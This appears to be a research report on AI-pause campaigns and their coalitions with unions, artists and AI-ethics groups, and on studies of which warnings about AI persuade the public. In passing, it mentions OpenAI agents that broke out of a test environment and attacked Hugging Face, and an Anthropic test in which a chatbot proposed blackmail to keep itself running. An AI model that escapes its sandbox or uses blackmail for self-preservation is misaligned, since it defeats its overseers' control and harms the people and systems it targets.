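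Transformer gives two attendance figures, an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly. Both can be right if at least 200 people missed the busiest moment because they left early, arrived late or came only for the assembly. But Pull the Plug had an obvious reason to count generously, and it could easily have counted people twice if they went to both the march and the assembly. About 300 is the safer figure for the march, and the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak later gave "more than 300". Either number is far more than the few dozen who joined PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

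### Did the marchers agree on a pause?

Outside Google DeepMind, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that people concerned about safety, ethics, labour, democracy and art had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." If he was right, the march illustrated Holly Elmore's argument that people with different fears can all support a pause.

The interviews in Transformer only partly support him. People who march past AI companies' offices on a Saturday probably do want those companies to slow down, in some sense. But a musician named Andy suggested a licensing scheme instead of a complete ban, with the authorities approving only legitimate uses of AI. That could take image generators off the market and still let OpenAI train a stronger model. The illustrators complained about scraping and replacement, but the article doesn't report what they wanted governments to do. It also doesn't quote anyone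 who had come because of a present harm and then decided that a pause was the answer.

The organisers had not fully agreed on one either. Lurken told Transformer that the AI-safety and AI-ethics camps both had good points, and that campaigners could talk about present harms alongside "less likely but very serious" future ones. Many PauseAI members would dispute "less likely". According to Yeni Şafak, the marchers demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause. That demand is very different from asking a citizens' assembly to decide.

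The march is good evidence that people outside the AI-safety camp attended and that two campaign groups worked together, though neither group was a union or an AI-ethics institute. Workers at two of the companies on the route turned to unions that spring instead. Google DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise to fight the company's supply of AI for military use. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that a Meta employee in London had begun signing up colleagues with a branch of the Communication Workers Union. Unlike a pause group, a union can bargain with an employer over surveillance, redundancies and military contracts.

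### A walkout to "freeze" AI

On 20 October 2026, people protested against AI development in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relayed a report by France 24. Many of the protesters were students who walked out of class. Irreplaceable, an American advocacy organisation then less than two months old, had called the walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

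The slogan comes from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recounts that Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Just over two years later, an estimated one million people marched to New York's Central Park in support. Forsberg thought earlier campaigns had put the public off with technical arguments about individual weapons. Her simple demand attracted labour unions, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities and Catholic bishops, and voters approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan had carried.

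Everyone in that coalition knew what they wanted the two governments to stop, but the demand for an AI freeze varied from place to place. In Florida, the television station WTXL described the demand as a pause on new AI development until the public has more say in how AI is used, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). The organiser of the Denver rally wanted a statewide moratorium and restrictions on data centres, and held the event outside the Public Utilities Commission (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Washington, a local station reported that students wanted to freeze data-centre development, then in the next sentence that they wanted to freeze AI development. Its information came from Irreplaceable (Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk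 out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*).

These are very different requests. A state can refuse permission for a data centre, but it can't stop OpenAI from training a model in another state. A ban on all new AI development would stop work that PauseAI would allow, such as developing a harmless program for reading X-rays. None of the local reports mentions a limit on computing power or a treaty, the two main parts of PauseAI's proposal.

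Irreplaceable's general programme is a little clearer. On its home page, the group promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defines the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, which is close to what the pause groups want. But *Our Plan* sets the deadline for binding regulations as late as 1 January 2030, even though the campaign's slogan ends in "Now".

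Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page advertising the walkout, began with extinction. It displayed warnings from two senators and five current or recent employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the five, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The accusation that the companies were "already stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate" came after these warnings. PauseAI's jobs campaign in the same year had put present harms before extinction.

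Students mostly talked about more immediate harms. At Florida A&M University, Dream Defenders members were worried about AI surveillance, and one student mentioned job applicants whom software had rejected before a recruiter saw them. The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines, an environmental engineering student, talked about the climate, classmates using AI to cheat, and computer engineers who had trained for four years for jobs that might not exist. One event can easily combine such present harms, but her concerns don't show whether the warnings about extinction had persuaded anyone to attend.

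Irreplaceable had planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. Before the day, local stations expected more than 50 locations or campuses to take part, and afterwards France 24 counted more than 50 cities. The event therefore seems to have been smaller than planned, but far more widespread than any pause group's earlier protests in the United States. It is hard to say how many people took part because the stations in Florida, Colorado and Boston gave no crowd sizes.

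### Who was behind the walkout?

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Protos, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, reported that one of Irreplaceable's strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and that the founder of an AI-safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated from the Center. Irreplaceable was paying each organiser $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses, and had not disclosed its donors.

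Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism and quoted a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. The charge is too strong for the walkout as a whole. Unions and charities pay organisers too, and nobody has shown that the students in Tallahassee or Golden were insincere. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were helping to spread such accusations for their own reasons, but granted that many groups warning about AI are well funded. Still, a campaign that complains about secretive technology companies ought to say who pays for it. Anton Leicht had warned that the AI industry would dismiss popular protests as manufactured if it could trace them to AI-safety money, and it could do so fairly easily here.

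People from the AI-safety and climate movements started the campaign, and other groups then added their names. The walkout is therefore not a case of labour groups starting a campaign of their own and later finding that they agreed with PauseAI.

Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI was among the 18 partners that Irreplaceable listed by mid-October. PauseAI US would have been the natural choice. It may have chosen to stay out, or it may not have been invited, and some of its members may have attended on their own. Of the listed groups already discussed in this report, only Stop the AI Race has a pause as its single demand. It asks each company to stop if all the others do. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had spoken at the group's San Francisco protest in March, so the two American groups had at least some contact.

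### The partners' own campaigns

Most of the other partners were progressive American groups. They included the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, the women's groups UltraViolet and Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. National Nurses United was the only union. There was no religious organisation, although the bishops had been among the nuclear freeze's most important supporters.

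A formal partnership is more than an endorsement, because the partners let Irreplaceable use their names to recruit people for a street protest on a particular day. But they had not agreed on a programme. In late August, Irreplaceable planned to build a base of supporters in 2026 and wait until 2027 to bring labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations together to write a shared agenda. The partners may therefore have put their names to a protest without committing themselves to a pause on frontier AI.

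National Nurses United is the most important example, because it has power in hospitals and has opposed some uses of AI for longer than the pause groups have existed. Its objections date from the 2000s, when hospitals introduced electronic records that could influence staffing and decide when patients should go home. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) described it as one of the most forceful unions on AI. The union argues that AI tools raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and treat some patients unfairly, but it accepts that AI could help its members.

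In its other 2026 campaigns, the union asked for things a hospital or state legislature could provide. In July, National Nurses United (2026) called for "common sense guardrails" on AI in North Carolina, alongside professors, public-service workers and opponents of data centres. On 27 August, hundreds of its nurses and their allies stopped traffic in eight cities, demanding that hospitals and politicians cut ties with the data company Palantir (National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026)). One week after the walkout, the union held its own day of action in six cities. Its invitation didn't mention AI, and instead called on healthcare executives to protect patients, refuse to work with the Trump administration and support free elections (National Nurses United's *Protect Our Patients and Our Vote National Day of Action*).

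National Nurses United lent its well-known name to the walkout, but most of its own effort went into problems that a pause wouldn't solve. A nurse could reasonably want both guardrails in her hospital and a freeze on stronger models, but the guardrails deal with software already on her ward, which a freeze on new development would leave in place. The union also didn't need a pause group's help to draw large crowds to its protests.

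Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, brought the union's own message to the rally at the State House in Boston, asking for "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)). A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored the event, which was planned to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety (Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)). Bach's speech is evidence that a union leader was willing to appear under the "freeze" slogan, but not that teachers want to stop frontier training, since schools can cut back on classroom technology without any change at Anthropic or OpenAI.

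Building unions have a direct reason to stay away. They regard data centres as a source of well-paid jobs and think a moratorium on them would hurt their members, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Viewers in Washington might have read the walkout's demand as a data-centre freeze, which much of the labour movement opposes. At a union convention in June 2026, leaders spoke under a banner reading "AI should work for us" and complained about surveillance at work, digital replicas of people and discriminatory algorithms. Their slogan suggests that AI will stay and that workers should get a better deal from it.

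### Older alliances and shared lists

Labour and creative groups were building their own campaigns on AI while PauseAI was still new. In October 2023, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future led an AI Day of Action with the Freelancers Union, United Musicians and Allied Workers and three other organisations. The six groups wanted to stop large companies from using copyright law to profit from machine-made work at artists' expense (Observer's *Fight for the Future’s Lia Holland On A.I. Copyright, Human Art* (2023)). PauseAI wasn't one of them.

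Parents and teachers have done much the same. In November 2026, an alliance of parents' organisations held rallies in seven American cities against Google's AI in schools, and the crowd in New York included union members and artists (Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026)). One New York coalition wants a two-year pause on generative AI in the city's public schools so that researchers can work out what part it should play. These campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to classroom use, which people can support without having a view on superintelligence.

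AI-safety groups have sometimes joined campaigns that labour groups began. By April 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, had gathered signatures for a worker-centred statement on AI. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America and Encode, the youth group that Leicht had held up as a model. The August version also listed the Future of Life Institute. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI appears between the Consumer Federation of America and the writers' unions, where both would fall alphabetically.

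Unions came closest to the pause groups' own demand when they signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, endorsing its prohibition on superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, are all listed as signatories alongside "Pause AI". But any of them could have signed because of the principles on work or children, and signing didn't make them partners of PauseAI.

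The version for the general public is even weaker, because someone could agree with all of it and still oppose a pause. Visitors to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* can read the clause on superintelligence, but the statement they sign supports AI that "serves humanity" and asks governments to hold powerful companies accountable.

### What the AI-ethics camp has said

No prominent AI-ethics researcher or institute appears to have said publicly whether they would march with a pause group. During the split of 2023, Timnit Gebru and her colleagues described talk of powerful digital minds as a distraction from exploited workers, so angry refusals might have been expected. The lack of public refusals doesn't show that these researchers are willing to march, because PauseAI may never have invited them, or they may have declined in private.

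Individual endorsements offer some hope for cooperation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed the declaration, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. She is one of the best-known critics of the power of technology companies, and the declaration's calls for criminal liability for executives and measures against concentrated power fit her usual concerns much better than its ban on superintelligence does. Her signature shows that she could accept the ban as part of a larger package.

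Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society, signed the Economic Policy Institute's statement on workers, as did the Future of Life Institute. The two camps agreed on a text about work that does not mention extinction. An AI-ethics institute can sign such a text much more easily than it can join a march where many of the signs predict human extinction.

AI-ethics groups also have their own allies and demands. The AI Now Institute published a coalition's statement supporting a "People's AI Action Plan", with contributions from Public Citizen and National Nurses United. Public Citizen's representative called for rules and accountability. Cathy Kennedy, then the nurses' president, said her members supported AI that improved patient care and opposed its use to cut labour costs. Both organisations worked with AI Now before they worked with Irreplaceable as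 partners in the October walkout.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist who co-wrote a book on AI hype with Emily Bender, made a similar argument nine days after the walkout, saying that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class" (Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*). On this view, the danger comes from employers who use AI to weaken their staff, whether or not it works well. A pause on stronger models would remove only part of that danger.

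Disagreement about the facts makes a closer alliance difficult. Some opponents of AI dismiss warnings of extinction as industry publicity, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. A critic who believes this would think a march about extinction helps to promote OpenAI. Some people in the AI-safety camp, in turn, think campaigners against data centres greatly exaggerate how much water the centres use. The London marchers cooperated for an afternoon without resolving this disagreement.

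### Who joined for longer?

The evidence on membership mostly concerns people who feared a catastrophe. A newspaper report carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva (*Pull the plug*) said that Pull the Plug had about 300 members in autumn 2026, most of them aged 20 to 40. The group had an anonymous funder who worked in the AI industry. Its members had taken up direct action, which PauseAI rejects, and one small team disrupted a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking.

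One of the team, a 28-year-old bartender named Emma, had never done anything like it. She joined after reading about OpenAI's agents breaking into the software platform Hugging Face, and about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Pull the Plug had offered a broad message, but Emma joined because of the most extreme danger. Under the entry-point argument, she would have joined over an issue like jobs.

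PauseAI grew for the same reason. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack became public, and 681 people signed up in the week of Coxon's warning, more than three times the monthly total earlier in the year. Some of them may also have been worried about their jobs, and many people who sign up never come to a meeting. But neither the jobs campaign nor the copyright campaigns are known to have produced a similar rise. The main evidence against this explanation is still the Australian chapter's estimate that about half its recruits care more about other problems.

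American protests had also drawn a narrow range of people. At Stop the AI Race's San Francisco protest in March, the marchers were mostly men and nearly all white (Transformer). Several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, but most people Understanding AI interviewed mainly feared that AI would take over and kill everyone.

In November 2026, PauseAI UK held another march in London. Yeni Şafak reported that hundreds of people attended and named no other organiser. All three marchers it quoted spoke mainly about extinction or loss of control. Chris, 33, wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and said the danger from superintelligence was separate from his worries about cyber security. Josh, 24, feared a machine smarter than all humans, and Alastair, 60, wanted international regulation to stop an "insane race".

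The contrast with February is striking, but three people can't represent a crowd of hundreds. One of the marchers Transformer interviewed in February also feared extinction, and the summer's events had given people new reasons to fear a loss of control. Even so, PauseAI UK brought out hundreds of people without Pull the Plug as a named partner, which it had not done in 2025.

At the end of October, Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled British opponents of AI, from artists and housing campaigners to schoolchildren. PauseAI's representative in the article was Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold because she thought AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She had leafleted, given public talks and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. There is not yet evidence that the wider appeals can produce this kind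 of lasting commitment.

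## Which messages about AI persuade the public?

In tests, warnings about jobs, children, weapons and the environment generally persuade people more than warnings about extinction do. Which of the four persuades most depends on the country and what researchers ask. No published experiment seems to compare jobs, children, art and extinction as reasons for a pause, and none seems to have followed people long enough to see who joined a campaign and stayed.

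People who worry about AI won't necessarily join a campaign. A father whose daughter confides in a chatbot might rank child safety above every other worry about AI and still oppose a new law, because he trusts the government even less than he trusts OpenAI. He might support the law but never go to a meeting. Or he might join a group after reading about a teenager's suicide and stop taking part within two months. Researchers know far more about which concerns people rank highly and which policies they support than about whether they join a group or stay in it.

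### Jobs and children in an American test

The claim that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI comes from the Seismic Foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the foundation as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety" in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. For its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

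Sources disagree about how much of the public is concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, put the share at around 60 percent in various polls, including Seismic's, and say it is holding steady. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says Seismic found that the share had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A share of 36 percent would fit the claim that existential risk comes last, while 60 percent would put it level with jobs and relationships. The first account is probably safer to rely on, because Trippenbach works for Seismic.

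The better evidence for Seismic's claim is a message test it ran in October 2025 with the digital agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs came first, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

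This method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate as "very important". But the scores are only relative. A participant who would have written to her senator after reading any of the four messages on the screen still had to call one of them the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues say the results show which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the participants only compared messages.

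Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored badly enough to lower the average for the whole mental-health theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The result for existential risk also depends on three sentences, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

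The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-ranked theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which matters to groups that recruit students. Messages about job loss also have a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely saw losing it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

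Seismic also looked for the kinds of people most likely to act. One group, which it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites", protests much more than average and worries a great deal about losing work to AI. They are also keen users of AI and more likely than most to trust it with their money or with mentoring their children, so PauseAI's jobs campaign might get them to march for job protection without turning them against new models. "World Guardians" seem more likely to support a pause. They are older, richer and more progressive, vote and sign petitions regularly, and worry about AI in warfare and politics even though they feel their own jobs are fairly safe.

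### Weapons and the environment in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger experiment in March 2026. The fullest published account, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, is second-hand and written by a technology founder new to AI safety. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition, which called for AI regulation, not a pause.

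Transformer, which saw research from the Lab at about the same time, instead reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. If both reports describe the same trial, as seems likely, the message that most alarmed people was different from the one that made them most willing to act. One possible reason is that British voters can object to a data centre in the next town but have little idea how to stop autonomous weapons.

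The post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated the index, so the real gap between extinction and the environment could be large or fairly small. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people acted. The Lab's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called for eight experimental groups. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in petition signatures could easily be due to chance.

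Polls show majorities worried about AI, but few people join campaigns. The Lab's proposal calls this a "mobilization gap". The Lab therefore planned to measure whether participants joined a campaigning group as well as whether they signed a petition, but the post gives no result for joining. The Lab also warned that a message that works in a survey might fail in real life. It asked for $52,750 for the research, and its recent funders had supported work on AI safety, climate and animal rights. It wanted advocates to use the results, so it had an interest in finding something usable. However, it registered its plan in advance, which left it less room to pick a convenient answer afterwards.

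According to the post, events confirm the trial's findings. Around 300 people attended PauseAI's London march in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town and stopped the project. These numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. Many of the London marchers had also come about data centres, art or corporate power, so the turnout doesn't measure how well extinction works as a message.

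Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, which also linked action to harm that is happening now and to concern for other people. But people who get angry about AI may already be the sort who sign petitions, so making a calm person angry wouldn't necessarily lead them to act.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The AI-ethics camp complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. This is partly a claim about psychology, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

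Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others five about present harms, and others five about benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between the groups. All participants then answered questions about the dangers and benefits of AI. In the final study, the questions covered how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

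The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point.

The results for present harms were mixed. In the first study, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't appear in the third and largest study. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

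People in the third study thought AI was less able to cause extinction than to cause present harms, and less likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This suggests that extinction does badly in message tests simply because people doubt it will happen. Trippenbach and colleagues prefer psychological explanations, arguing that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect how people think about AI. If disbelief is the main obstacle, evidence that AI can escape control should help more than gentler wording.

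The experiments measured beliefs right after people read a few headlines. They can't show whether politicians spend less time on workers after a meeting about superintelligence, or whether a foundation that funds one cause gives less to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The ethics camp's complaint was largely about these institutions, so it could still be right.

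### Agreeing with a rule

Majorities support many rules on AI. In a British survey, *UK AI Compass*, 67 percent wanted tighter restrictions on children's use of AI, and 70 percent said creators must give permission and receive payment when their work trains it. Although most of the public backs the artists, PauseAI got no uptake when it approached a large group of them directly. People who support these rules also don't necessarily support a pause.

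Public opposition to AI weapons can weaken quickly. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when people imagined that another country was already working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). An argument about weapons could therefore turn some listeners against a pause unless they believe China would join it. PauseAI's demand for a treaty offers an answer to that worry, but campaigners would have to explain it as part of the same argument. They could also propose milder rules. In a poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 percent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, as Rocco reported in *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons*.

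There is little evidence on support for a pause itself, and most of it concerns people who have heard about the risk of extinction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that people who know of the risk often support a government-mandated pause, as do some people who don't know of it. Awareness may not be the cause, because people already suspicious of AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Asking participants their views before and after, or comparing them with people who read something else, would have been more reliable.

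The latest tests suggest that campaigners might not have to choose between talking about present harms and talking about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, ran "dial tests" in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The message that worked with all four groups began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then turned to the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, followed by future catastrophes and finally government action (Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026)).

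PauseAI had used a similar order in its jobs campaign. The Hugging Face attack gives campaigners a real event to cite between warnings about losing work and warnings about losing control, which they lacked in 2025. But the focus groups heard a case for "safety guardrails", and people who support guardrails may not support a halt. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another.

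Most of the other tests took place before the summer of 2026, so they may underrate how persuasive warnings of extinction are. Jacob Coxon's warning that September went viral and brought PauseAI hundreds of sign-ups within a week. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed the claim and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Message tests mostly hold the messenger constant, so their anonymous sentences miss the effect of an insider resigning and a senior colleague agreeing with him.

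### When the popular message recruits fewer people

A message can win in every test described so far and still leave a group with fewer committed members. Suppose a pause group spends the same amount on two advertisements, and the one about jobs reaches more people because more people share it.

| Stage | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| People who sign a petition | 10,000 (10 percent) | 1,200 (3 percent) |
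| Signers who join the group | 200 (2 percent) | 120 (10 percent) |
| Joiners still active a year later | 20 (10 percent) | 48 (40 percent) |

The jobs message produces more than eight times as many signatures and more new members, but fewer than half as many people who are still active after a year. It would produce an equal number of people still active after a year if 24 percent of its new members stayed active that long, instead of 10 percent.

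The assumption behind the last row is that people who join over extinction find that the group's meetings, speeches and demands are about what they fear, while those who join over jobs might find that a union does more for them. This could be wrong, because extinction is frightening and people who think about it every week may burn out, whereas a worker has a practical reason to stay. No pause group appears to have published figures that would settle this, though a group could easily collect them by asking each new member why they came and checking a year later who still attends.

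The better message also depends on what the group needs. A member of parliament deciding how to vote would probably notice 10,000 signatures from her constituents but never hear of the 48 activists. Those activists would be much more useful to a chapter that needs people to book rooms, train stewards and run stalls every month.

Online video has the same problem on a larger scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. That reach may well be worth buying, but a view only records that someone watched, perhaps for just a few seconds.

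### Alarm on demand?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks this kind of research is harmful. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from spring 2026, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He thinks the "anti-AI coalition" began looking for other messages after warnings about extinction failed to alarm enough people.

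Ng bases this on a large study by "a UK group" that he doesn't name, probably Social Change Lab. The country and date fit, and so do the results he reports, in which messages about extinction failed while those about warfare and the environment did better. He also says that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. That sounds more like the American test, since the British trial gave jobs a middling score and apparently didn't cover children and AI companions, so he may have combined the two studies.

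Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose blog Ng credits for the study, had already criticised two AI-safety groups for adapting their warnings to different audiences. The groups had found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats, according to a summary by the newsletter Ben's Bites.

Ng fears that exaggerated worries will produce bad laws. He compares them to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged, and which led to millions of early deaths from dirtier fuels. He argues that the public already thinks data centres do far more environmental damage than they do, and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He has a point about layoffs, but his defence of data centres is weaker, because although they may be very efficient for the work they do, that doesn't help neighbours whose electricity bills have gone up.

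Campaigners can reply that every movement chooses which of its true concerns to stress. Extinction Rebellion, for example, worked with the behavioural scientist Ganga Shreedhar to test which social-media messages got the most attention (Shreedhar 2026, *Tell, don't ask*). Few people would call a climate group dishonest for emphasising floods in one town and heatwaves in another. Someone who believes AI threatens both jobs and human survival can likewise talk about jobs to accountants. Pause groups would also be foolish to ignore evidence that their favourite message puts people off.

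This reply works only if the campaigners believe what they say, and testing messages can tempt them to go further. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to keep itself running. The video flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, the Inquirer reported. The new title had some basis in a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, but he chose it because it got clicks.

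A pause group would be harder to defend if it acted on the British index, where environmental harm came top with a score of 100. An activist who led with data centres' water use because of that score, while thinking the worries about it were exaggerated, would entirely deserve Ng's criticism.

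## Have the movements' own aims become blurred?

The pause groups have changed their formal demands since 2023, but not into demands about jobs, art or children. Their public messages have broadened more than their demands have. In at least one PauseAI chapter, many new members care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

A group's formal demand is what it asks governments or companies to do. Its public message is the reasons it gives strangers for supporting the demand, and its members' motives are their own reasons for taking part. These can change separately. A chapter could hand out leaflets about layoffs and recruit people who mostly worry about layoffs without changing its demand, if it still asked only for a treaty on frontier AI. Another chapter, full of people terrified of extinction, would change its demand if it started asking for mild safety tests because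 politicians would agree to them.

### PauseAI's demand

PauseAI began in 2023 by asking for a summit and a pause, and by October 2024 it was proposing a treaty with technical limits. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", eventually with a binding international treaty. The demand has remained recognisably the same, and PauseAI has never made the pause depend on what happens to jobs, artists or children.

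The newer wording is vaguer about which systems would have to stop. Da Rui and Fournes write only "advanced", and the jobs campaign refers to the most dangerous systems. Such wording won't go out of date as quickly as a limit at GPT-4's level, but it would let a minister announce a pause on dangerous systems and then decide that no model in training was dangerous.

The jobs campaign also leaves out one of PauseAI's two conditions for ending the pause, that democratic institutions can control the new models. An accountant would probably care more about this condition than about proof of safety, because a parliament with control over a new model could reject it for harming employment. Campaign pages have to be short, so PauseAI may well still hold the full position, but it left out the part most relevant to a campaign about work.

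Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. In the discussion of their post, PauseAI described its real product as a large body of citizens who understand catastrophic risk. Those citizens could also support other policies, such as an international AI agency or "red lines" (things no developer may do).

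This flexibility makes sense for people who want to prevent extinction, but it works less well for anyone who supports a pause for another reason. If PauseAI replaced its call for a pause with a red line against AI that copies itself, members who fear extinction would still gain something, but the accountant would have supported a campaign that no longer protected her job.

Some PauseAI chapters make milder demands. The German chapter published a statement, signed by 152 professors, calling on the German government to support red lines. The French chapter collected AI-safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections. These requests are easier for politicians to accept than a treaty, but they are still about AI safety. If PauseAI's demands have softened, the cause seems to be the need to win over politicians rather than pressure from artists or workers.

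PauseAI US has also used loose language. Under the name PauseAI, it invited supporters to a rally at the US Capitol on 13 April 2026. It first asked for "regulations on unsafe, superintelligent AI" and then for help to "ban unsafe AI". Congress could regulate such AI by requiring a test before release, which is much less than a ban.

### Stop AI's demand

Stop AI's demands seem to have narrowed, if they have changed at all. In its long proposal, from late 2024 or early 2025, Stop AI wanted a permanent ban on AGI and a separate set of bans on "current harms". Besides AI-generated media and tools that a profession had voted against, these covered:

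- AI for mass surveillance and censorship;
- the open release of large models;
- AI in fields where biased training data makes it do more harm than good, such as the handling of insurance claims.

The group also claimed that polls showed a majority already wanted AI development to stop. But in the polls it cited, 72 percent of Americans wanted development to slow down and 63 percent wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. Someone could hold both views and still oppose a plan to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4.

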